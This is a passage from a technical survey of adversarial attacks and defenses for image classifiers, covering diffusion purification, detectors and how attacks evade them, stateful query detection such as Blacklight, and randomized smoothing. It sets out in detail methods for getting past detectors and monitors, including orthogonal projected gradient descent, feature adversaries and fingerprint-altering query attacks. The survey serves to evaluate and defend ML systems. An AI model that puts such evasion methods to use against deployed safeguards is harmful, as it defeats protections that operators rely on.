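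Kassis and colleagues' comparison with Liu and colleagues calls for similar caution. Liu and colleagues' corrected AutoAttack left DiffPure with 56.25% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues got 30.86% under what they describe as the same procedure, where an image fails if any of 20 final purifications fails. But Liu and colleagues describe using the 20 runs to choose the most harmful image, which is a gentler test, so stricter scoring could explain much of the 25-point difference.

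### A majority vote

Kassis and colleagues propose that the defender purify each image several times and return the most common label. They recommend this as the normal way to run and test diffusion purifiers. It protects against lucky draws, as any majority vote does, and on CIFAR-10 it raises DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images by two or three points. They varied the number of copies, using it for both the attacker's scoring and the defender's vote:

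| Copies | DiffPure: any failure | DiffPure: majority | GDMP: any failure | GDMP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

With 128 copies, DiffPure keeps nearly half its accuracy, but purifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 26.5 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds with one copy and 6.5 seconds with ten.

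DiffPure's score in the any-failure column hardly changes between 10 and 128 copies. About a sixth of the images survived 128 purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps, which luck can't explain. This is close to the 16.80% that Liu and colleagues found when the attacker knew the noise. They used a different diffusion model and classifier, though, so the match is probably partly a coincidence. Both experiments suggest that DiffPure removes perturbations from some images and that the rest of its score depends on chance.

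On ImageNet, with eight copies and a perturbation budget of 4/255, DiffPure in front of a WideResNet-50-2 had a robust accuracy of 29.69% under a majority vote and 12.11% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39%.

### Do attackers need anything besides accurate gradients?

Wang and colleagues built DiffHammer because they think averaging gradients is the wrong way to attack a purifier this random. Different random draws can require opposite changes to the image, so their gradients cancel in the average. Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma, and Dbouk and Shanbhag had already found the same problem in random ensembles of networks.

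DiffHammer alternates between estimating which of the sampled purifications a single perturbation could defeat together and updating the image with a gradient that gives those purifications more weight. It combines the gradients at the purifier's output and sends the result back through only one representative purification. This takes about a tenth of the computation needed to differentiate through all ten and weakens the attack only slightly. Wang and colleagues also prove that when the best perturbations for two groups of purifications are far enough apart, attacking the average does less damage than attacking one group alone.

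Kassis and colleagues disagree. They prove that an attack with exact gradients acts on the whole denoising process and steers the purifier towards images that the classifier gets wrong. On this view, draws can't be divided into a fixed vulnerable set and a fixed safe set, because the attacker can change which draws are vulnerable, and extra losses and weights like those in DiffAttack and DiffHammer only distort the gradient.

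The two theorems are compatible. An attacker can steer the purifier, as Kassis and colleagues prove, and still find that different random draws pull the attack in opposite directions. Their experiments give mixed evidence on how often this happens with real images. With corrected gradients and a majority vote, DiffHammer did about as well as the plain attack on DiffPure and nearly nine points worse on GDMP. DiffAttack matched the plain attack on DiffPure and was slightly stronger on GDMP. On ImageNet with the DeiT-S classifier, it left 42.21% accuracy, compared with 32.81% for the plain attack.

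The exception is DiffHammer on DiffPure when one failure is enough. It reduced robust accuracy to 10.16%, against 17.19% for the plain attack, a difference of 18 images out of 256. Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to random variation, but that seems too hasty for a gap this large. DiffHammer concentrates on the largest group of random draws that share a weakness. If that group makes up 30% of all draws, ten tries will almost certainly include one of them, but the majority vote will usually still be correct. Such an attack should therefore be better at finding one failure than at changing a majority vote, although it was not on GDMP.

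So accurate gradients account for most of the progress, and testing a new purifier with DiffHammer or DiffAttack alone would be unwise. Running them alongside the plain attack is still worthwhile, because an evaluator can keep the worst result for each image.

### A low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues' most damaging attack is not limited to the usual perturbation budget. They reasoned that majority voting withstands ordinary perturbations because these change each pixel independently, and the purifier's noise masks many of the changes. They therefore expected changes that vary smoothly across neighboring pixels to survive better.

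The attack adapts a method for removing watermarks from images. It passes the image through a series of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. An ordinary blur uses the same weights for every pixel, but here each pixel has its own, and the attacker adjusts them all by gradient descent to make the classifier fail. Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, the attack limits LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that compares how a neural network responds to the original and altered images. The limit is 0.05, which earlier work had found too small for people to notice.

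When the defenses took a majority vote over 128 copies of each CIFAR-10 image and eight of each ImageNet image, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% and 3.13% with two CIFAR-10 classifiers and to 0% with three ImageNet classifiers. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.39%.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the others, because the attacker may change some pixels by more than 8/255. They also aren't evidence that purification is worse than adversarial training, which usually protects only against the kind of change used in training. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure kept 0.78% accuracy. But they undermine one of DiffPure's main attractions, its apparent resistance to unforeseen attacks. Kassis and colleagues report that StAdv, which left 55.0% accuracy in the original tests, also defeats these purifiers when the gradients are correct, although it visibly distorts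 large ImageNet images.

### Purifying for a robust classifier

Nie and colleagues reported that combining purification with adversarial training gives more robustness than either alone. Wang and colleagues tested two adversarially trained classifiers behind each of the three purifiers. The table shows average accuracy under the strongest of their four attacks.

| Classifier | Alone | With DiffPure | With GDMP | With likelihood maximization |
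|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.0% | 51.75% | 58.26% | 56.48% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 49.27% | 51.57% | 53.10% |

No purifier improved either classifier, and DiffPure made both worse. If one failure in ten is enough for the attacker, the combinations of purifier and classifier are 12 to 25 points worse than the classifier alone. The purifier adds random failures that a deterministic classifier doesn't have.

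Liu and colleagues had more success training the purifier itself. Their method repeatedly looks for perturbations that make a classifier fail after one denoising step, then teaches the diffusion model to remove them. Diffusion models expect normally distributed noise, so the method first ranks the values in the perturbation and replaces each with the value of the same rank from a sample of normal noise. This keeps the pattern of the attack but makes its values normally distributed.

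On CIFAR-10, the training raised DiffPure's accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% under PGD with 20 steps, and from 48.93% to 55.76% with 200 steps. It also raised accuracy when the attacker knew the random numbers, which is better evidence that the purifier removes more of the perturbation. Under the corrected AutoAttack, the gain was only about two points, from 56.25% to 58.20%. On ImageNet, accuracy under the stronger PGD attack was 35.31% before the training and 35.83% after it. A trained purifier also protects classifiers that were not used in its training. But 55.76% is lower than good adversarial training reaches on the same network.

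Adding more noise to the denoising steps raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by four points. The extra noise also makes each gradient estimate less reliable, so some of this gain may disappear against an attacker who averages the estimate over more random draws.

### Compression as purification

Lossy compression discards details that people hardly notice, such as adversarial perturbations. JPEG was an early candidate defense, but it failed once attackers replaced its rounding steps with differentiable substitutes. Newer compressors are neural networks, and some of them replace the lost detail with plausible invented texture, such as leaves on a tree.

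Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found in *Keep It Real* that this ability, which they call realism, makes a large difference. Realism is how closely the reconstructed images, as a group, resemble natural ones. Some compressors have a setting for it, so the researchers could compare the same network at low and high realism. The figures are for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255. HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior.

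| Compressor | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19% | not available |
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% |
| ELIC | 16.43% | not available |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% |
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% |

Räber and colleagues tried hard to break these defenses. They used ordinary PGD through the compressor, BPDA with the identity function, and BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor. They also tried to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible, and computed gradients at one realism setting to attack another. They checked for gradient masking and concluded that it was not the cause of the robustness.

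This result is more interesting than most because the compressors are deterministic, so none of the 34.50% accuracy comes from random luck. Accuracy also falls as the budget grows, as expected when an attack is working, with CRDR dropping to 21.18% at 8/255 and 7.98% at 16/255. But most of the attacks ran for only ten steps, which is few by current standards, and MRIC faced only plain PGD. Even 39.00% is about what an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored under the stronger AutoAttack in Nie and colleagues' comparison. Räber and colleagues present realism as an obstacle for attackers to overcome, which seems right until somebody has tried longer attacks.

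### A new record under the old attack

In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, which they call a record for both purification and adversarial training. Their purifier uses much more noise than DiffPure, both in the first stage and during denoising. It corrects the image along the way so that the result lands in what they call a ring around the incoming image, close enough to keep the picture recognizable but not so close that it keeps the perturbation.

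NADD's 44.23% comes from AutoAttack, which overestimated DiffPure's robustness. Nguyen and colleagues say that their defense does not rely on obscuring gradients, but they also conjecture that the extra noise plays an important role in "deceiving white-box attacks". This is close to what Liu and colleagues found to be the weak part of DiffPure's robustness. DiffPure scored 44.39% under AutoAttack on the same dataset and at the same budget, before better gradients and a majority vote reduced it to 29.69%. NADD's score may also fall under a similar evaluation.

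NADD should at least be easier to test. It takes 29 denoising steps and 1.08 seconds per image, while the slowest earlier purifier in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison takes 47 seconds. With so few steps, an attacker can differentiate through the whole purifier without a surrogate or the adjoint method, and can use far more random draws for each gradient.

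## Do detectors of adversarial examples survive an attacker who knows about them?

A detector can reject an image, whereas a purifier has to label every image, even one it has failed to clean. Detection looks easier because it only requires recognizing that an image has been tampered with, not working out what the image really shows. The clean-or-adversarial tests inside the CLIP defenses are detectors of this kind.

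### Scoring a detector

A detector computes a score for each image and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary images it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Researchers often set the false positive rate at 5%, which is high for a busy service, since a site that receives a million ordinary photographs a day would reject 50,000 of them.

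Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at a low false positive rate. If every adversarial image scored above 95% of clean images but below the other 5%, the AUROC would be 0.95, but the detector would catch no adversarial images at a false positive rate of 4%.

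A bigger problem is that a detector's score depends on which attack made the adversarial images. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) tested a CIFAR-10 detector called the honeypot defense. It had an AUROC of 0.994 against images from an attack that takes a single gradient step. They then searched within the usual budget of 8/255 for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. Every attack succeeded when the detector was set to reject 5% of clean images, and 92% succeeded when it was set to reject half of them.

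The AUROC of 0.994 was accurate for the images used to compute it. But an attacker can try any image within the perturbation budget and use the detector's gradient to find one that it accepts.

RobustBench has no way to score a rejection, so detectors need their own version of robust accuracy. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a clear definition. Write $\bot$ for a rejection. The detector fails on an image $x$ with label $y$ if

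$$f(x)\neq y\quad\text{or}\quad f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for some }\hat x\text{ within distance }\epsilon\text{ of }x .$$

Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the defense doesn't fail. The detector can reject altered images without penalty, but rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything has a robust accuracy of zero.

### Ten detectors in 2017

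In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject and defeated them all. Three were second networks trained to recognize adversarial images. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and the others used other statistical tests, blurring or randomness.

The tests of each detector used attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method but not its parameters, so the attacker trains a copy on other data, creates adversarial examples that fool the copy, and tries them on the real detector.

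Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Two of the second-network detectors show most clearly how an attacker who knows about a detector can defeat it. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, and Gong and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no network. On handwritten digits, these detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of adversarial images made by a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner adapted the same attack to the defended systems, it succeeded every time.

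To attack Gong and colleagues' detector, they merged the two networks into one classifier with an extra class. Let $Z_F$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes and $Z_D$ the detector's output, which is positive for a rejection. The merged classifier keeps the $N$ logits and adds

$$G(x)_{N+1}=(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j .$$

With logits of 12, 2 and 1, a detector output of 0.5 gives the extra class 18, so it wins and the input is rejected. An output of −0.5 gives the extra class 6, and the classifier's label stands. An ordinary attack that makes a wrong class win therefore gets past both networks. Carlini and Wagner chose this function because it is mostly linear. A loss that varies by several orders of magnitude is very hard to balance against the size of the perturbation, and they found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

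The detectors did force slightly larger changes. The average length of the perturbation, measured over the whole image, rose from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 with Grosse and colleagues' design and 2.31 with Gong and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%. The designers had not claimed robustness on that dataset, where catching even 70% of the zero-knowledge attacks required a false positive rate of 40%.

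When the attacker doesn't know about the detector, detecting adversarial examples is easy enough that a chatbot can sometimes do it. Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial assistants with altered photographs, showed three of them an image of a woman beside its altered copy. The assistants said that the two pictures showed different people. But when asked which picture had been manipulated, all three chose correctly because the noise was visible. The attackers had limited the size of the noise but had not otherwise tried to hide it.

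### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann found that adding random noise changes the logits of adversarial images differently from those of clean ones. Their 2019 detector, "The Odds are Odd", uses a statistical test based on this difference.

Tramèr and colleagues included this detector among their thirteen case studies and broke it with a method called a feature adversary. The attacker picks an ordinary image $x^*$ from another class and alters his own image until its logits match those of $x^*$:

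$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|z(x+\delta)-z(x^*)\|^2 .$$

A standard attack pushes the wrong class's logit as high as it can, which may produce logits that no natural image would. The feature adversary attack instead tries to match the logits of a natural image. This gives the attacker a single goal, with no need to balance fooling the classifier against fooling the detector. Tramèr and colleagues recommend the method against detectors generally.

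They also use this case to illustrate consistent losses. A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If a loss is inconsistent, an attacker could optimize it perfectly and still fail, and the designer would mistake that failure for robustness.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested the same detector against an attacker who can't see inside it and trains a substitute on its answers. The detector improved on the undefended network by an average of 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by only 2.32 points on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. A plausible explanation for the larger gain is that the attacker can't use rejected images to train the substitute. This works only if the detector is accurate and rejects few ordinary images.

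New detectors are still sometimes tested with adaptive attacks designed for other defenses. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a detector based on how linear a network is around an image. It reports that neither the attack on "The Odds are Odd" nor the attack on another of the thirteen defenses weakens this detector much. Those attacks target the weak points of other designs, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would hold up against an attack designed for it.

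### When the two goals conflict

To beat a detector directly, the attacker has to make the classifier choose a wrong label and also keep the detector's score below its threshold. The usual method adds the two losses:

$$L(x')+\lambda\, g(x').$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss for the wrong label the attacker wants, $g$ is the detector's score, and the attacker tries to make both small. Bryniarski and colleagues explain why this often fails. The attacker doesn't know the right weight $\lambda$ in advance, and the weight that works at the start of the search may not work at the end. The search then tends to use up the perturbation budget on a goal it has already met, which they call perturbation waste. For example, it might produce an image that easily passes the detector but that the classifier still labels correctly.

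Their simpler remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time. At each step, the attacker lowers $L$ if the classifier doesn't yet give the wrong label, and lowers $g$ if it does.

This can also go round in circles, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions and each step undoes the last. Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. Write $u=\nabla L(x')$ and $v=\nabla g(x')$. The attacker moves against

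$$u-\frac{u\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v\quad\text{while the label is still right},\qquad v-\frac{u\cdot v}{u\cdot u}\,u\quad\text{once it is wrong}.$$

(The paper prints the projections the other way round, but its text describes this rule.)

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the gradients of the classifier's loss and the detector's score are $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. A plain step against $u$ lowers the classifier's loss by 1 but raises the detector's score by 0.6. The projected direction is $u+0.6v=(0.64,\,0.48)$. A step against it lowers the loss by 0.64 and leaves the detector's score unchanged, at least for small steps. If the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the projection would be zero and the method would give the attacker no direction to step in.

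Bryniarski and colleagues used both attacks on four detectors that nobody had broken:

- The honeypot defense plants patterns during training that gradient attacks are likely to find, then rejects images whose activations resemble those patterns.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the classifier's internal activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a twin that sees a transformed version of the image.
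- SPAM, from research on hidden messages in pictures, looks at the differences between neighboring pixels.

The attacker had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than producing just any wrong label. The table gives the better result of the two attacks.

| Detector | Data | Success reported by designers, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 8/255 | Same, with half of clean images rejected |
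|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| SID | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SPAM | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

The selective attack sometimes did better than the orthogonal one. On DLA at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack 37.4%. On SID, the orthogonal attack was slightly ahead. Anyone testing a detector should therefore run both, and Bryniarski and colleagues discourage using their attack without understanding the defense.

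The SPAM result is a little weaker than the others, because the attackers rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of its original classifier. For the honeypot defense and DLA, the attackers sent their images to each defense's designers, who confirmed that the images got past it.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to expect that good detectors will remain hard to build, although the failures so far might only mean that nobody has built one yet. The theorem shows how to turn a detector with a given robust accuracy at distance $d$ into a classifier that never rejects an input and has at least the same robust accuracy at distance $d/2$.

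The classifier works as follows on an image $\hat x$, which may be altered:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $d/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the detector's label for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take an original image $x$ on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker move it by at most $d/2$ to $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is right, because $\hat x$ is within $d$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come up empty, since $x$ itself is within $d/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but

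$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac d2+\tfrac d2=d ,$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ is also right. The new classifier therefore succeeds on every image on which the detector is robust.

Suppose images are points on a line, with cats at 0 and dogs at 10. A detector labels images up to 2 "cat" and images from 8 "dog", and rejects everything between. It is robust at distance 7, because a cat moved that far is either still labeled "cat" or rejected. A classifier built from this detector is robust at half that distance. If an attacker moves a cat to 3.4, the detector rejects it, so the classifier searches every point within 3.5 of it, from −0.1 to 6.9. The detector labels every image it accepts in that range "cat", so the classifier answers "cat". Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

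The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance $d/2$, one can build a detector that is robust at distance $d$. The detector runs the classifier on $\hat x$ and searches within $d/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects $\hat x$, and otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

Suppose the classifier labels $x$ and everything within $d/2$ of it correctly. The detector then accepts the unaltered $x$, because the search finds no other label. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $d$ to $\hat x$, some midpoint $m$ lies within $d/2$ of both, so the classifier labels $m$ correctly. If the classifier labels $\hat x$ wrongly, the search finds a different label at $m$, and the detector rejects $\hat x$. The proof needs midpoints to exist, which they do for the usual ways of measuring perturbations. This construction lowers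 accuracy on unaltered images, because the detector rejects any image on which the classifier is not robust.

Neither construction is practical. For a CIFAR-10 image at $d=8/255$, the search covers up to nine values for each of 3,072 colour values, or about $10^{2931}$ images. Replacing the exhaustive search with gradient descent towards an accepted image would produce a purifier with an inner loop and lose the guarantee.

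### What published claims would imply

Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to judge whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. He compares two hypothetical claims for CIFAR-10. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 would have immediately raised suspicion, since the best figure known to him was about 79%. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would have seemed less remarkable. But by the theorem, such a detector implies such a classifier, though not necessarily one that is computationally efficient.

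He then examined 14 published detectors. Most of the papers gave separate error rates, so he subtracted these from 100% to get a lower bound on robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 detector mislabelled 5% of clean images, missed 19% of adversarial images and rejected 20% of clean ones, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The table gives six examples, named after the detectors' designers. Budgets written without a fraction limit the length of the perturbation over the whole image.

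| Detector | Data | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST digits | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
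| Roth and colleagues ("The Odds are Odd") | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

None of the 14 papers mentioned that its results would amount to a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks. The claim in the table's first row can't be right, because 8.9 is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could often replace a 3 with a real 8.

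This check catches only implausibly good claims. "The Odds are Odd" (last row) made a modest claim that passes the check, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke the detector.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that each of the 12 claims implies a robust classifier that would take impractically long to run. Such a classifier may exist, so the theorem doesn't prove that any of the claims is false or that robust detection is impossible. Tramèr accepts this, and also that the existence of a robust classifier would not be surprising, since people are robust to small changes in photographs.

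He argues that the constructed classifier's slowness probably doesn't help it much. It needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence he cites suggests that data rather than computing power limits robustness. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images and fails on new ones. The classifier also uses its unlimited computing only to label images, not to train. This evidence is reasonable, but it covers only the methods people have tried, and nobody has proved that enormous searches at test time are useless.

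Provable defenses fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately designed detector had 37% at 8/255. At double those budgets, 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr is careful about this case because unlimited computing does help with proofs, since one could prove robustness by checking every image in the budget.

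The factor of two also means that a detector can outperform the best classifiers at the same perturbation size without implying that a better classifier exists. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 could match theirs at 4/255, which is noticeably higher than theirs at 8/255. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker can change a block of pixels arbitrarily, because patch size doesn't behave like a distance. Tramèr left open whether a similar result could relate randomized defenses to deterministic ones.

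### Watching the sequence of queries

Some detectors look at a user's earlier images as well as the current one. An attacker who can't see inside a model has to send it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, and a defender can watch for that. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) found that one such attack needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries on an undefended model and another needed 30,000 to 35,000.

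An early design compared only queries from the same account, so an attacker could avoid it by using several accounts. Blacklight, the best-known design, compares all queries with one another. It rounds pixel values coarsely, so that nearly identical images become identical, and cuts each image into short windows of pixels. It computes a fingerprint of each window and checks a sample of the fingerprints against a database of past ones. If enough match, it flags the query.

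OARS, Feng and colleagues' attack on such systems, first probes the detector to learn how much random noise a query needs to avoid being flagged. It then runs an existing attack with that much noise added to its queries. In Lee and colleagues' tests on 20 ImageNet images, OARS beat Blacklight on 35% of the images with one underlying attack, using about 23,000 queries on average, and on 55% with the other, using about 41,000. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10, where images are small and noise does more damage.

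Lee and colleagues also found an easier way to evade Blacklight, by changing its fingerprints. The attacker picks one pixel in each window and raises or lowers its value by a full rounding step. Each change alters the fingerprint of every window that contains the pixel but hardly changes the image. They combined this with the Boundary Attack and evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings, without the long probing that OARS needs.

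Blacklight can also flag innocent users. Lee and colleagues tested it on 100 attack sequences and on sequences of 50 similar but harmless pictures, using CIFAR-10. At the default settings it caught every attack, but it also flagged all 100 sequences of security-camera stills and 97 of 100 sequences of noisy copies. After they tuned it to avoid these false alarms, it caught 53 of the 100 attacks.

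Their own detector adds a check on the model's answers. During an attack, the probability of the original label drifts as the attacker makes progress, whereas for camera stills it fluctuates without a trend. A run of similar images is flagged only if a statistical test finds such a drift. The detector also makes the rounding partly random, with a secret offset. It caught all 100 attacks in the same test and flagged no harmless sequence.

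OARS failed against the first stage of this detector on all 20 images of each dataset, but 20 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The paper reports no attack aimed at the second stage. An attacker who knows about that stage could shuffle queries or mix in decoys so that the probabilities show no trend, although this would slow the search.

All these systems protect only against attackers who learn by querying the model. Zhang and colleagues computed their altered photographs on public CLIP models and could send each one just once, so there would have been no suspicious sequence of queries to detect.

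### How recent detectors test themselves

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) bases its detector, RLT, on how attacks spread through a network. In the paper's experiments, the difference between clean and attacked copies of an image usually jumped at a few layers instead of growing evenly. A jump beyond the normal range appeared in 87.5% of attacked pairs and in 3.6% of pairs where the change was harmless, such as a flip or a crop.

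RLT looks for signs of the jump in a single image, because it doesn't have the clean copy. Small networks trained only on clean images reconstruct the middle layers' outputs from the last layer's, and RLT treats a large error in just a few layers as suspicious. A second score compares how much the predicted probabilities change under a few mild transformations of the image with how much the internal features change.

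Yun and colleagues tested RLT much more thoroughly than most earlier designers tested their detectors. They attacked the full system with PGD, using BPDA for the steps without useful derivatives. The attack's loss rewards misclassification and penalizes a high detector score with weight $\lambda$. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a false positive rate of 5%.

| Attack | What it targets | Result for RLT |
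|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Classifier only | AUROC 99.99% |
| SimBA, 1,000 queries | Classifier only | 97.62% robust accuracy |
| Orthogonal projected gradient descent | Classifier and detector | 33.70% robust accuracy |
| PGD on the joint loss, $\lambda=0.25$ | Classifier and detector | 23.39% robust accuracy |
| PGD on the joint loss, $\lambda=1$ | Classifier and detector | 20.72% robust accuracy |

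The detector gets a nearly perfect score on the measure such papers usually report first, but it misses most attacks aimed at it. Orthogonal projection was 10 to 13 points weaker here than the plain joint loss it was meant to replace. The conflict that Bryniarski and colleagues described does occur. On 1,000 adversarial images, the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering the reconstruction score pointed in opposing directions 99.8% of the time, with a median cosine of −0.762. At that angle, projection still leaves about 65% of a gradient's length, so the attacker still has a substantial gradient to follow.

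Even 20.72% overstates RLT's robustness, because Yun and colleagues count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and they ignore false positives. Ignoring false positives matters most when the detector rejects many ordinary images. At a false positive rate of 50%, RLT scores between 68.53% and 74.83% under the same joint attacks. Under Tramèr's definition it could not score above 50%, because each wrongly rejected ordinary image counts as a failure. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried random restarts or stronger attacks designed for the detector.

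Other defenses train the detector on attacks designed to fool it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker looks for images that fool the detector and the defender adjusts the detector's parameters in response. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, on images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's chosen label.

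They also attacked older detection scores directly for comparison. The simplest score rejects images on which the classifier is not confident. Others use the total size of the logits or the distance between an image's features and those of its class. Under attack on CIFAR-10, these scores had AUROCs between 0.6% and 3%, where random guessing would give 50%, so they usually rated adversarial images as more normal than real photographs.

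The verifier's AUROC was 79%, and it caught 39% of adversarial images at a target false positive rate of 5%. About 57% of successful attacks on the classifier got past it. Under a different attack, which limits the total length of the perturbation to 3.0, 96% got past the verifier. This attack had a larger budget, since changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255 gives a length of only 1.74, and the verifier had never trained on such changes. In a single comparison, removing training on the joint attacks lowered the AUROC from 82% to 1%, so nearly all the benefit comes from a form of adversarial training. The method is named after its bank of typical activation patterns, which is used to make harder training images. The bank raised accuracy on clean images but slightly weakened detection.

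The best score that Yun and colleagues report also comes from adversarial training. With an adversarially trained classifier, RLT's robust accuracy under the joint attack rises from about 21% to 93.3% at a false positive rate of 5%. Tramèr's theorem allows a rough check. If the classifier labels about 85% of clean images correctly, which is typical for such networks, the score corresponds to roughly $0.85\times 93.3\%-5\%$, or 74%, under his definition. That would imply a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. The best one he knew of had 79%, so 74% is not absurd, but it is high for a network with fewer than two million parameters.

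All the figures for RLT and the verifier come from the teams that designed them. Their joint attacks improve on the fixed attacks of earlier papers, but the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked had also looked strong in their designers' own tests.

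## Which randomized or purifying defenses come with a proof?

A few randomized defenses have a proven lower bound on accuracy that holds against any attack, whereas a better attack may still defeat the newest detectors. One of the randomized defenses purifies images with a diffusion model, much as DiffPure does.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses for randomized smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an image. Take any classifier $f$ and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

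$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+n)=c\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the noisy copies label A with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ answers A for every altered image $x+\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. Evaluators usually set $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$.

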